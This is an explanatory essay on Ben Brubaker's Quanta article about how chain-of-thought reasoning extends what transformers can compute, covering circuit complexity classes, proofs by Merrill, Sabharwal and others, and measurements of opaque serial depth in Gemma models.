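# Ben Brubaker's Quanta article on why chain-of-thought reasoning helps transformers compute

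## What Brubaker's article says, and the ideas it relies on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do better on a problem when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call this practice chain of thought. In the Quanta Magazine article *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, the science journalist Ben Brubaker looks for an explanation in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

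Brubaker's article reports on research and does not argue for a position of his own. He quotes seven researchers, including William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved the main results. Quanta Magazine's author page, *Ben Brubaker*, lists the article under 21 March 2024. Brubaker is a staff writer at the magazine. In *About me*, he says that his background is in experimental physics and that he joined Quanta in October 2022 to cover theoretical computer science.

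### The argument of the article

Brubaker begins with the example of adding two 20-digit numbers. Few people can do this at a glance, but anyone who can add small numbers can do it column by column on paper. Eran Malach, a machine learning researcher at Harvard University, told Quanta Magazine that people don't solve such problems by staring at them: "We actually walk through the steps." Language models also tended to fail on calculations with many steps. In 2022, a team at Google showed that models could solve problems that had seemed beyond them if they were asked for step-by-step solutions. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, spread quickly, though nobody could fully explain why it worked.

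Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the bare instruction "let's think step by step" helps a model, and so do worked examples that contain wrong reasoning. Giving the model useful information to imitate therefore can't be the only reason the steps help, and writing them seems to have an effect of its own. Complexity theory offers a possible explanation for this effect. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, of the University of Wisconsin, Madison, told Brubaker that he welcomed such analyses because they "remove some of the magic."

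Brubaker traces the difficulty to the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Training adjusts these little by little until the model predicts each next word of a text well. Since every word of a training text already exists, a transformer can work on all the predictions at once, and engineers can divide the work among many processors. Earlier networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, while the largest transformers had more than a trillion by 2024. David Chiang, of the University of Notre Dame, said that training models of the necessary size is not practical "unless it's parallelized." After training, though, a model produces one word at a time, and each new word depends on the words before it. The parallel design no longer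 helps at that stage, and some researchers began to suspect that it had a drawback.

Theorists set training aside and ask what a transformer could compute if someone could choose its parameters freely, which they call its expressivity. In 2019 Barceló and two co-authors proved that an idealized transformer that feeds its outputs back in as inputs can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a general-purpose computer. The proof needed unrealistic assumptions. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) single out infinitely precise numbers and arbitrarily powerful subnetworks.

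Merrill, now at New York University, and Sabharwal, of the Allen Institute for AI, had started talking in 2021 about more realistic assumptions. "It just seemed like it's a simple model," Sabharwal said, so it had to have limits that they could identify. They proved that a transformer whose first output must be its final answer cannot solve any problem outside a certain complexity class. Theorists think that many mathematical problems lie outside it, even fairly simple ones such as solving linear equations. Merrill told Brubaker that transformers are "quite weak" if they are expected to answer immediately. Brubaker concludes that parallelism did limit what transformers can compute, which fairly describes the theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel would face similar limits, but they call that idea speculative.

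Writing down intermediate results helps a transformer get around its limits because it can use each result on its next pass through the network, however the prompt is worded. In May 2023, a team at Peking University identified mathematical problems that should be impossible for a transformer answering at once, and showed that intermediate steps make them possible. That October, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. Brubaker returns to addition to explain why the number matters. Adding two 20-digit numbers takes twice as many column sums as adding two 10-digit numbers, so a few steps should not help much on a long input. According to his account of the proofs, chain of thought only really begins to help once the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, and many problems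 need far more. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University praised the work's thoroughness ("They really pinned this down"). Merrill was less enthusiastic about the technique itself, saying that it "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a transformer.

The article ends with two caveats. First, a proof that some choice of parameters solves a problem does not imply that training will find those parameters, a reservation Merrill and Sabharwal also make about their own results. Second, a proof of impossibility means only that no transformer solves the problem perfectly in all cases. Hsu pointed out that there might be special cases that a transformer "could handle just fine." The first caveat is more serious, because it leaves open the question of learnability, or what training finds. The impossibility results still apply to trained models, since training cannot produce a model that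 gives perfect answers if no choice of parameters does.

Brubaker still thinks this kind of analysis is useful as a template for comparing architectures that might one day replace transformers. Chiang valued it because people now use language models so widely that it is easy to overestimate them, and "there's actually a lot of things that they don't do that well."

### What the article leaves out

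Brubaker does not mention a caveat that Merrill and Sabharwal attach to their theorem. Their negative results hold only for "large enough" inputs, so a transformer may easily solve small instances of a hard problem. For someone who wonders whether a chatbot can solve three equations in three unknowns, this probably matters more than either of the caveats in the article, because the theorem doesn't apply to a case that small.

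Brubaker also does not name any complexity class. He refers to TC0, the class that limits what transformers can compute when they answer immediately, only as "a specific complexity class." Omitting the names is reasonable in a general magazine, but it hides how the results fit together, because the whole argument depends on which classes contain which. The article does not name the paper by Li and colleagues either, although they had posted closely related results in February 2024, a month before it came out.

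The largest gap in Brubaker's article comes from later developments, which have dated its account of how models come to write steps. In March 2024, chain of thought was mainly something that a user asked for in a prompt. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that the company had trained to use its chain of thought productively. It did so through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine's glossary *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) defined reasoning as a chain of thought "self-generated by some AI models," without mentioning users or prompts. The theorems still apply to such models, because they do not depend on what causes a model to write its steps.

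### How a transformer computes

Brubaker refers to words, but a language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words or parts of words. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. It then revises these lists in a series of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes the two parts of each layer.

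Attention comes first, and moves information between positions. From each token's list the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token j matters to token i, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After a fixed rescaling this gives a score s(i, j). A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

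weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [sum of exp(s(i, k)) over all visible tokens k]

Token i then receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, the visible tokens are token i and those before it. The second part of the layer, a feedforward network, then processes the list at each position separately.

A computer can process all the positions in a layer at the same time, because none of them depends on another's result from that layer. The layers must run in order, because each one works on the output of the one before. A single pass through all the layers produces one new token. A transformer with 50 layers therefore goes through 50 stages in sequence whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand, and a longer input only adds work within each stage that can be done in parallel. The number of operations that must happen one after another is the depth of the computation,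 and in a single pass the architecture fixes it in advance.

Chain of thought changes this. Let f be the function that takes a text and gives the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal define a step as one application of f, with the result attached to the end of the text:

text after k + 1 steps = text after k steps, followed by f(text after k steps)

Each new token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where another 50 stages can build on it. Li and colleagues' intuition is that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can do, while T steps of reasoning raise that limit to T. Unlike the number of layers, T can grow with the input.

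### Circuits, growth and complexity classes

Researchers turn this intuition into theorems by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, a standard model of parallel computation. Bits (0s and 1s) enter a circuit and pass through gates, never in a loop. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between entering the circuit and leaving it.

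Suppose a circuit must check whether eight bits are all 1. If it uses two-input AND gates, it needs four gates to combine the bits in pairs, two to combine those results and one to produce the answer, which gives it size 7 and depth 3. A single AND gate with eight inputs can do the same check with size 1 and depth 1. Size measures the total work, and depth measures how long the work would take with unlimited processors.

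Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. For n = 1,000, the logarithm of n (to base 2) is about 10 and n squared is a million. Doubling n to 2,000 raises the logarithm to about 11 and n squared to four million. A quantity is polynomial in n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Theorists use the same growth rates to describe the length of a chain of thought, measured in tokens written before the answer. Polynomial chains can quickly become very long, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that so many passes through a large model are probably intractable in practice.

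Four complexity classes matter for the proofs. The circuits in the first three rows all have polynomial size.

| Class | What may solve the problem | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR take any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs | Grows with log n | Tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects |
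| P | An ordinary computer in polynomial time | No separate limit | Solving linear equations |

Each class contains the one above it if one simple procedure can generate the circuits for every input length. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so it lets a circuit count. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority, which makes AC0 strictly smaller than TC0. Circuits of two-input gates can compute majority in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains TC0. An ordinary computer can evaluate an NC1 circuit gate by gate, so P contains NC1.

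The example for NC1 shows what circuits can do with logarithmic depth. Someone shuffles five cups 1,000 times, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and after about 10 rounds, a single combined shuffle. Nobody knows how to do this in a fixed number of rounds, even with majority gates, and Li and colleagues say it is widely conjectured that TC0 does not contain the problem.

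It remains a conjecture because nobody has proved that the larger classes are actually larger. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. This is why Brubaker writes that linear equations are "thought to" lie outside the class containing every problem a transformer can solve when it answers immediately. A theorem that relies on such an unproved separation is conditional, as is much of what theorists know about the limits of transformers.

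Addition, Brubaker's opening example, is at the easy end of this order. The schoolbook method works through the columns one at a time because each carry may depend on the one before. But a carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all those possibilities at once, for all columns, in a fixed number of levels. So the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal proved does not rule out adding 20-digit numbers in a single pass. When a chatbot gets a long sum wrong, there must be another cause, perhaps the method it happened to learn in training.

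## Proofs about answering in a single pass

### From a transformer to a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved their limit on immediate answers by converting a transformer into a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes log precision, which means that for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has at most c × log n bits, for some constant c. That many bits are enough to record a position in the text, so one token can point to another, but far too few to hold the whole text.

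Log precision makes most of a transformer easy to convert into a circuit. A function of c × log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a table of the answers to all of them. Each possible input has its own AND gate, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. Counting the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size. For n = 1,000 and a 20-bit input, the table has about a million rows, or n squared. Such circuits can compute every attention score and every feedforward network, at all positions at once.

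The exception is the weighted average in attention, where a token may have to add up n numbers. Together these numbers have too many bits for a table of polynomial size, so the circuit needs majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal turn each number into a long integer, add the integers exactly, and round the total at the end. Theorists already knew that TC0 circuits can add n integers in fixed depth.

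For a transformer with d layers, and a summing circuit of depth s, the whole circuit has

depth = 3 + d × (9 + 2s)

With 50 layers, the circuit has depth 453 + 100s. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Whatever its parameters, a log-precision transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0.

The final theorem concerns uniform TC0, where "uniform" means that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, each circuit could contain a separate built-in answer for its input length, and some circuit families would then solve problems that no computer can. Uniformity allows a fair comparison with ordinary classes such as P.

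The bound is also close to the best possible. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any TC0 circuit of depth d written out in its input. Li and colleagues later proved that log-precision transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0 if their internal lists of numbers can get longer with n and each input length can have its own transformer.

Merrill and Sabharwal called their speculation about other parallel architectures the "parallelism tradeoff". They reasoned that TC0 is roughly the class of problems that enough processors can solve in constant time, which is work that suits such architectures. They also considered that the limits might help by narrowing the range of computations that training has to search, but had no evidence for this.

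### Rounding and the AC0 bound

Under log precision, numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. Actual hardware uses a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, and rounds after every addition instead of once at the end. Li and colleagues pointed out that rounding after every addition matters for the proof. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits. Then (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 10, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 11. The TC0 method for adding n integers depends on regrouping them, which can change the result when every addition is rounded.

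Li and colleagues proved a tighter bound for transformers that use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition, showing that a single pass stays within AC0. They treat the running total as a machine with finitely many states, one for each number the bits can represent. Adding the same number to two totals and rounding the results never reverses their order. A machine that tracks whether a count is odd or even has to swap two states back and forth, which would reverse their order. The running total therefore cannot count, even in this simple sense, and AC0 circuits can simulate it.

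This bound implies, without relying on any conjecture, that no fixed-precision transformer can decide in a single pass, for bit strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is odd. For log precision, Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound with repeated rounding for fixed-point numbers, which always have the same number of digits after the point. They left the question open for floating-point numbers, the kind that models use.

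### Rearranging five objects

TC0 circuits can compute parity because they can count. Tracking the five shuffled cups, which theorists call the word problem for rearrangements of five objects, is a better candidate for a problem beyond TC0. Li and colleagues use a yes-or-no version, in which the task is to decide whether a list of rearrangements returns every object to its starting place.

A rearrangement can be written as five digits, one for each place, giving the place that the new object comes from. A list of three rearrangements then works like this:

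| Rearrangement | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | A C D E B |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | A C D B E |

The objects do not return to their starting places, so the answer is no. The order of the rearrangements matters. Applying the second before the first would give C B D E A instead of A C D E B, so a circuit can't solve the problem just by counting how often each rearrangement occurs.

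David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and that AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation replaces each gate of an NC1 circuit with a list of rearrangements. Applying the whole list leaves the objects in their original order if the gate outputs 0, and moves all five in a cycle if the gate outputs 1.

For an AND gate whose inputs have the lists P and Q, the new list is P, Q, undo P, undo Q. If either P or Q has no effect, everything cancels. If both have an effect, the four parts may not cancel because order matters, and for suitable cycles the result is another cycle of all five objects. With four or fewer objects, repeating this step always ends in no effect. A NOT gate only adds a fixed rearrangement to the list. Each level of gates makes the list at most about four times longer, so a circuit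 of depth log n produces a list of about n squared rearrangements, which is still polynomial.

A corollary of Barrington's theorem is that NC¹ contains exactly the problems solved by circuits of polynomial size and constant width. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026) starts from this result. A constant-width circuit passes only a fixed amount of information from one stage to the next. Someone following the five objects likewise needs to remember very little but has to keep updating it.

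If TC0 contained the word problem, fixed-depth circuits could solve any NC1 problem by first translating it into the word problem, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no log-precision transformer can solve the word problem in a single pass for lists of every length. The same holds for fixed-precision transformers without any conjecture, because the word problem is provably outside AC0.

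### Is TC0 smaller than NC1?

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody appears to have proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, lists the question as open and describes how close a proof may be. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a TC0 circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. At depth 3 the exponent is only 1.07. In 2019 Chen and Tell showed that TC0 and NC1 differ if a bound of the same form holds for an NC1-complete problem and for every c above 1.

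A known obstacle to proving much stronger bounds is that the usual methods would also break certain pseudorandom functions that TC0 circuits can compute and that cryptographers believe are secure.

A list from August may be out of date, because AI systems have been settling questions in this field quickly. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* about new AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But none of the nearly fifty newest entries, up to 21 November, in ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the field's main report series, announces a result on TC0 and NC1.

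There is also indirect evidence that nobody had proved TC0 and NC1 equal. Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026), in *Applicative theories can count*, wrote on 10 November that it was still unknown whether NC1 differs from the counting hierarchy, a class that seems vastly larger. Uniform TC0 is already known to be smaller than the counting hierarchy, so a proof that TC0 equals NC1 would have shown that NC1 is smaller too.

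### Addition and linear equations

Two of the mathematical examples in Quanta Magazine look different in light of these classes. The first is adding long numbers. The method of checking every possible carry at once is called carry lookahead, and it fits in one formula. Number the columns from the right. Let g(j) be true if the digits in column j add up to 10 or more, so that the column produces a carry, and let p(j) be true if they add up to exactly 9, so that it passes on a carry it receives. Then

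carry into column i = OR, over all j < i, of [g(j) AND p(j+1) AND … AND p(i−1)]

In 3,652 + 1,349, the units add up to 11 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so they pass the carry on to the thousands, and the answer is 5,001. When two 20-digit numbers are added, there are 210 possible routes for a carry. Adding longer numbers requires a circuit with more gates but no more depth.

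Addition is therefore within even the tighter AC0 bound for fixed precision. This includes computing the leading digit, which a model normally writes first and which can depend on every column to its right.

The second example, solving linear equations, needs a qualification. Merrill and Sabharwal list the problem "find x such that Ax = b" as P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be translated into it. The version known to be P-complete also requires every unknown to be zero or more. For example, the only solution to x + y = 1 and x − y = 3 is x = 2, y = −1, which this condition rules out. The condition makes the problem much more expressive because equations can then represent inequalities. If s is at least zero, x + s = 5 means that x is at most 5. Linear programming deals with systems of such inequalities.

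Theorists have long known that, without that condition, polynomial-size circuits can solve linear equations in depth proportional to the square of log n. If this version of the problem were P-complete, every problem in P would have circuits nearly as shallow, which most theorists doubt.

Brubaker's statement that linear equations are thought to lie outside the class is still right, because linear equations can express the word problem. Five unknowns represent the order of the objects after each rearrangement, and equations such as "place 1 now equals place 2 before" connect each order to the previous one. Solving the system gives the final order, so a single pass that could solve all linear equations could also solve the word problem. A single pass therefore cannot solve the plain version if TC0 is smaller than NC1. For the P-complete version, it is enough that TC0 is smaller than P, which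 is a safer assumption.

### Exact answers and long inputs

The theorem that a single pass stays within TC0 does not rely on any unproven conjecture. Conjectures are needed only to conclude that a particular problem is out of reach, and some are safer than others. Merrill and Sabharwal's list also includes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. A single pass cannot solve it unless TC0 equals NP, a class that contains all of P and probably much more.

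The negative results also concern exact answers on every input, so a transformer might still handle special cases, as Daniel Hsu pointed out. Random lists are not an easy special case of the word problem, however. Given any list g1, g2, g3 and so on, one can choose random rearrangements r1, r2, r3 and so on, and replace g1 with "g1, then r1", g2 with "undo r1, then g2, then r2", and continue in the same way. The new list is completely random, and its result is the original result followed by the last r, which is easy to undo.

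A circuit that was right on 90 per cent of random lists could therefore solve any list by disguising it in many different ways and taking the most common answer. If TC0 is smaller than NC1 even without the uniformity condition, no single-pass transformer can maintain 90 per cent accuracy on random lists as they get longer.

The restriction to long inputs also matters for the word problem. Pairwise merging combines a million rearrangements in 20 rounds. A transformer needs a layer or two for each round. Attention fetches the neighbouring rearrangement, and the feedforward network looks up the combination in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. With ideal parameters, a 50-layer transformer could therefore handle a list of a million rearrangements in one pass. The theorem guarantees failure at some length, but that length may be far longer than any input a user would type.

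### Measuring the depth of actual models

For an actual model, a number would be more useful than a statement about growth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), at Google DeepMind, proposed one called opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything a person could read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure gives the depth of a single pass.

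To calculate a network's depth, the researchers break the network into simple operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as 1, and so does applying a function to one number. Adding k numbers in pairs counts as log₂ k, rounded up. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a function, for 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for 1 + 2 = 3. The total depth is 9.

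Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program to automate the count. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used the program on Gemma 4.

| Model | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
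| Gemma 4 E2B | – | 8,978 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | – | 10,886 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | – | 21,235 |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 13,750 |

The Gemma 3 figures are for the longest text each model accepts, and the Gemma 4 figures are for 256,000 tokens. Text length has little effect on the figures. For Gemma 3 1B the formula is 4,370 + 8 × log T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 operations.

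These are all upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The definition is based on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model, and finding that circuit is generally intractable. So the researchers measured a circuit they knew to be correct, the model's own sequence of operations. The program's figures are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand because the program misses some shortcuts.

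In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) lowered the figure for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. Some of the reduction comes from a more generous count that treats any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation. The rest comes from rearranging the work, such as calculating scaling factors alongside other operations instead of before them.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text, has a bound of 608,016 if its intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. Engels and colleagues found evidence for the lower figure when they reduced those states to a few likely tokens at each position and the model performed no worse.

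These figures are only a partial answer to the objection about long inputs. They apply to a real model at a real input length, and the model can't do a task in a single pass if the task requires a longer chain of operations. But to show that a particular task is beyond the model, someone would also have to prove that it needs a chain of several thousand operations, and theorists can't yet prove such bounds for natural problems.

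The measure is more useful for comparing models. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open models, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters would be only about twice as deep.

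## Proofs about what written steps add

A transformer's depth grows slowly as the model gets larger, but each step it writes adds another full pass through its layers. Theorists have worked out how much a transformer can gain from writing steps and how that gain depends on the number of steps.

### From an idealized transformer to school mathematics

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) contains the proof Brubaker mentions that an idealized transformer can match a Turing machine. Their transformer simulates the machine step by step and may keep writing for as long as it needs. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, its next state and whether the head moves left or right, based on its current internal state and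 the symbol under the head.

A transformer can work out what is in a tape cell from the record of earlier steps, even though it has no tape. Suppose the head writes X on cell 1, moves right, writes Y on cell 2 and moves back left. Attention adds up the moves and gets zero, which means the head is back on cell 1, then finds the last visit to that cell and copies the X. A feedforward network applies the fixed table of rules.

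The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits, mainly to label positions in the text. Without these labels, the transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input, so it can't distinguish "ab" from "abab" or determine whether the number of a's is even. Labels with a fixed number of bits only enlarge the alphabet, and Pérez and colleagues concluded that their transformer is then no longer as powerful as a Turing machine. The proof also needs hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, whereas actual models use softmax to spread the weight across tokens.

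The Peking University team in Brubaker's article assumed log precision instead and studied more familiar problems. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, looked at arithmetic expressions and at systems of linear equations with a unique solution. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, so that each number fits in one token. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve either problem in a single pass at every input length. But five layers are enough to evaluate an expression of any length one operation at a time. Modulo 7, for example:

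(5 + 4) × 3 = 2 × 3 = 6

Four layers are enough to solve the equations by eliminating one variable at a time. Each line of the chain copies everything that has not changed, so the number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the expression's length.

Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems. One example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one word into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. The cost for the first j letters of one word and the first k of the other depends on only three earlier entries:

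cost(j, k) = the smallest of
- cost(j, k−1) + the price of an insertion
- cost(j−1, k) + the price of a deletion
- cost(j−1, k−1) + the price of a replacement, if the two letters differ

For two 20-letter words, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries. A transformer of fixed size can write out such a table if the table's size grows polynomially with the input length, its rules are simple, and each entry depends on a fixed number of input tokens and earlier entries. In this proof, the researchers let the model write each entry as a list of numbers instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary.

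### Simulating a circuit one gate at a time

Li and colleagues proved the more general result that T steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates, even at fixed precision. They store the circuit's wiring in the position labels. Each label gives the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs.

Their example is a circuit with two input bits, numbered 1 and 2. Gate 3 is NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3. With the input bits 0 and 1, the computation goes like this:

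| Position | Bit at this position | Instruction in the label | Bit written next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (input) | The next bit is an input | – |
| 2 | 1 (input) | NOT of position 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (gate 3) | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 (gate 4) | – | – |

At position 2, attention fetches the 0 from position 1, the feedforward network flips it, and the model writes a 1. At position 3, attention fetches the bits from positions 2 and 3, which are both 1, so the answer is 1. If both inputs had been 1, gates 3 and 4 would both have given 0.

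In the circuit, gate 4 depends on the output of gate 3, so the circuit has depth 2. But by the time the transformer computes gate 4, the value of gate 3 is already a token. That token enters at the first layer, just as the input bits do, so the pass for gate 4 needs only enough layers to compute one gate, even if a million gates came before it.

For this to work, the token has to record the gate's output. A dot is the same whether gate 3 outputs 0 or 1. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly.

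With polynomially many steps, fixed-precision transformers can solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, including every problem in P. The word problem takes about n steps, because the model can write down the current order of the five objects after each rearrangement. The proof's main weakness is that the position labels contain the whole program, so a longer input, which needs a bigger circuit, also needs a different transformer.

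### Simulating a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this weakness by simulating a Turing machine, whose table of rules is the same for inputs of every length. They proved that a single transformer can simulate t(n) steps of the machine on an input of length n by taking t(n) steps of its own. Each token records the new state, the symbols written and the head moves from one machine step. As in the 2019 proof, the transformer uses attention to work out the contents of a tape cell from this record.

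The new proof manages with log precision, but it has to get around the fact that attention computes averages and not sums. If the head is on cell 3, the average of its moves may be 3/10 at one point in the text and 3/12 at another, so the two numbers don't match although the cell is the same. Merrill and Sabharwal combine each average with 1/10 or 1/12, which attention can also compute:

(3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/12, 1/12, −3/12, −1/12)

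Transformers routinely normalize such lists, which here means rescaling each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Both lists have the same proportions, so normalizing makes them identical. Lists for different cells remain different, so attention can find the earlier visits to a cell.

Write TIME(t(n)) for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) for those that some transformer solves with about t(n) steps of chain of thought. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the upper bound, the theorem is:

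TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The upper bound comes from counting the transformer's work. It makes n + t(n) passes, each attending to at most n + t(n) tokens. Memory is also bounded, because a machine simulating the transformer can store the tokens written so far and recompute everything else, using only about t(n) + log n cells.

The upper bounds hold for log-precision transformers in general, but the simulation itself needs three changes to the usual design:

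- Saturated attention: the highest-scoring tokens share the weight equally, and all others get none.
- Strict masking: a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself.
- Projected pre-norm: a layer can select part of a list of numbers before normalizing it.

Saturated attention is probably the most serious of these. Softmax can imitate it if you multiply all the scores by a large number, but in this construction the gaps between scores shrink as the text grows, so the multiplier has to keep growing. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, showed how to simulate Turing machines with ordinary softmax and low precision. They keep the scores well apart and let the transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format is enough for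 texts of up to about 10^38 tokens, whereas rounding can break the earlier constructions on short texts even at 32 bits.

### How many steps make a difference

The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input:

| Number of steps | For n = 1,000 | What a log-precision transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| log n | 10 | Nothing outside TC0 |
| n | 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine solves in linear time, and the word problem in particular |
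| n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route of one-way links leads from one point of a network to another |
| Any polynomial | – | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row is exact because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the upper and lower bounds meet.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that transformers with logarithmic chains stay within the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory, a class that may be larger than TC0. Li and colleagues prove a tighter bound with a simple argument. If each token is a single bit, there are only 2^10 = 1,024 possible chains of ten steps. A circuit can check all of them at once to see whether the transformer would have written every token in each chain. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is still polynomial in the input length, so the circuit needs only a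 fixed amount of extra depth. Transformers with logarithmic chains therefore stay within TC0 at log precision and AC0 at fixed precision.

These results broadly support Brubaker's statement that chain of thought only really begins to help once the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the input. But that threshold is not exact. A sufficiently wide transformer could look up the combined effect of about log n rearrangements in one step, which would let it solve the word problem in roughly n / log n steps. The lookup table would be very large, but its size would still be polynomial in n. Merrill and Sabharwal wrote only that a linear number of steps "may be required" for many problems.

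At fixed precision, the proof that written steps add power doesn't rely on any conjecture. Neither a single pass nor a logarithmic chain can compute parity, but n steps can, by keeping a running result. For the input 1 0 1 1, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the number of 1s is odd. At log precision, parity doesn't show a gain because TC0 contains it, and the claim that n steps make the word problem newly solvable assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

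### Lower bounds and a hierarchy

A simulation shows that a certain number of steps is enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues proved how many steps some problems require. Their proofs cover transformers with an especially strict form of hard attention, in which each head picks exactly one token.

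| Problem | Steps required | Steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Proportional to N | Proportional to N |
| Multiplying two N-bit numbers | Proportional to N | Proportional to N log N |
| Median of N numbers | Proportional to N | Proportional to N |
| Finding a route in a network | Proportional to the length of the list of links | The same |

The schoolbook method of multiplication takes about N² steps, so the N log N method, which uses Fourier transforms, is a large improvement.

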